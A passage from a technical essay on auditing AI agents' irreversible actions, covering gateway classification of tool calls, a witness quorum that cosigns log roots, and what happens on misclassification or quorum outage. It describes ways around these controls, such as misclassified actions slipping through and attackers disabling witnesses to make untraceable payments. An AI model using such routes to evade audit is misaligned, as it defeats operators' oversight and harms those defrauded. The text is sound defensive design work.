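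A gateway between agents and tools is a natural place to apply the rule. Li and colleagues describe one that Alibaba has run for eight months. It reads the body of every request to check which tool the agent is calling and whether the agent may use it. This typically adds 3 to 16 milliseconds per call, so checking for an irreversible action there would take little time compared with the 1.25 seconds for the quorum. The gateway also turns each operation of an older cloud service into exactly one tool, so someone could label the operation that deletes a server once and have the label apply to every agent.

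#### When the classification is wrong

The rule protects only the actions that the software classifies correctly, and there are no measurements of how often it would do so. If it misclassified 0.1% of 10,000 irreversible actions a second, ten actions a second would proceed with only a local record. Marking too many actions as irreversible is safer but slower. If suppliers marked 10% of calls as irreversible, they could submit 100,000 extra roots a second, restoring the load that batching was meant to avoid.

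Some actions don't fit either group. A web search is usually a harmless read, but if the agent puts a password in the search text, nobody can take it back. Ten small transfers may each be easy to reverse but add up to a loss that is hard to reverse. When the software can't tell which group an action belongs to, as with many shell commands, it should wait.

As with sampling by risk, it is safer if the operator doesn't classify its own agent's actions. A bank could refuse any transfer from an agent that arrives without a cosigned receipt, however the operator classified it. This works for banks and cloud providers because they can set conditions for all their customers, but not for commands that an agent runs on its own company's machines.

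The witnesses also can't judge whether a payment is legitimate, because they see only hashes and will cosign a checkpoint that covers a fraudulent payment as readily as any other. Waiting for a quorum ensures that the evidence survives, but somebody else has to stop the payment.

#### When there is no quorum

If four of the ten witnesses fail or refuse to sign, every irreversible action stops. At 10,000 such actions a second, an hour without a quorum delays 36 million of them. The public witnesses have no availability guarantee, so they can't yet support this rule for payments. An attacker could also stop these actions by flooding four witnesses with traffic.

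During recovery, the 100,000 companies could each commit their held records with one root, and the shared log could take all the roots in about ten seconds. The held payments would then reach the banks almost at once, including some no longer wanted because the price had changed or a person had already paid. Held actions therefore need an expiry time, after which the agent has to decide again whether to take them.

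*Agent Flight Recorder* lets every action proceed during an outage, which avoids the stoppage but means an attacker could make an untraceable payment by disabling the witnesses first. Still, some irreversible actions can't wait. Revoking a stolen key or shutting down an overheating machine does more good than an unprotected record does harm, so operators should list such actions in advance and let them proceed on a local record. For payments, a named person could release individual transfers up to a fixed amount and sign each exception. An attacker who disabled the witnesses would still have to deceive that person, and could take no more than the limit each time.
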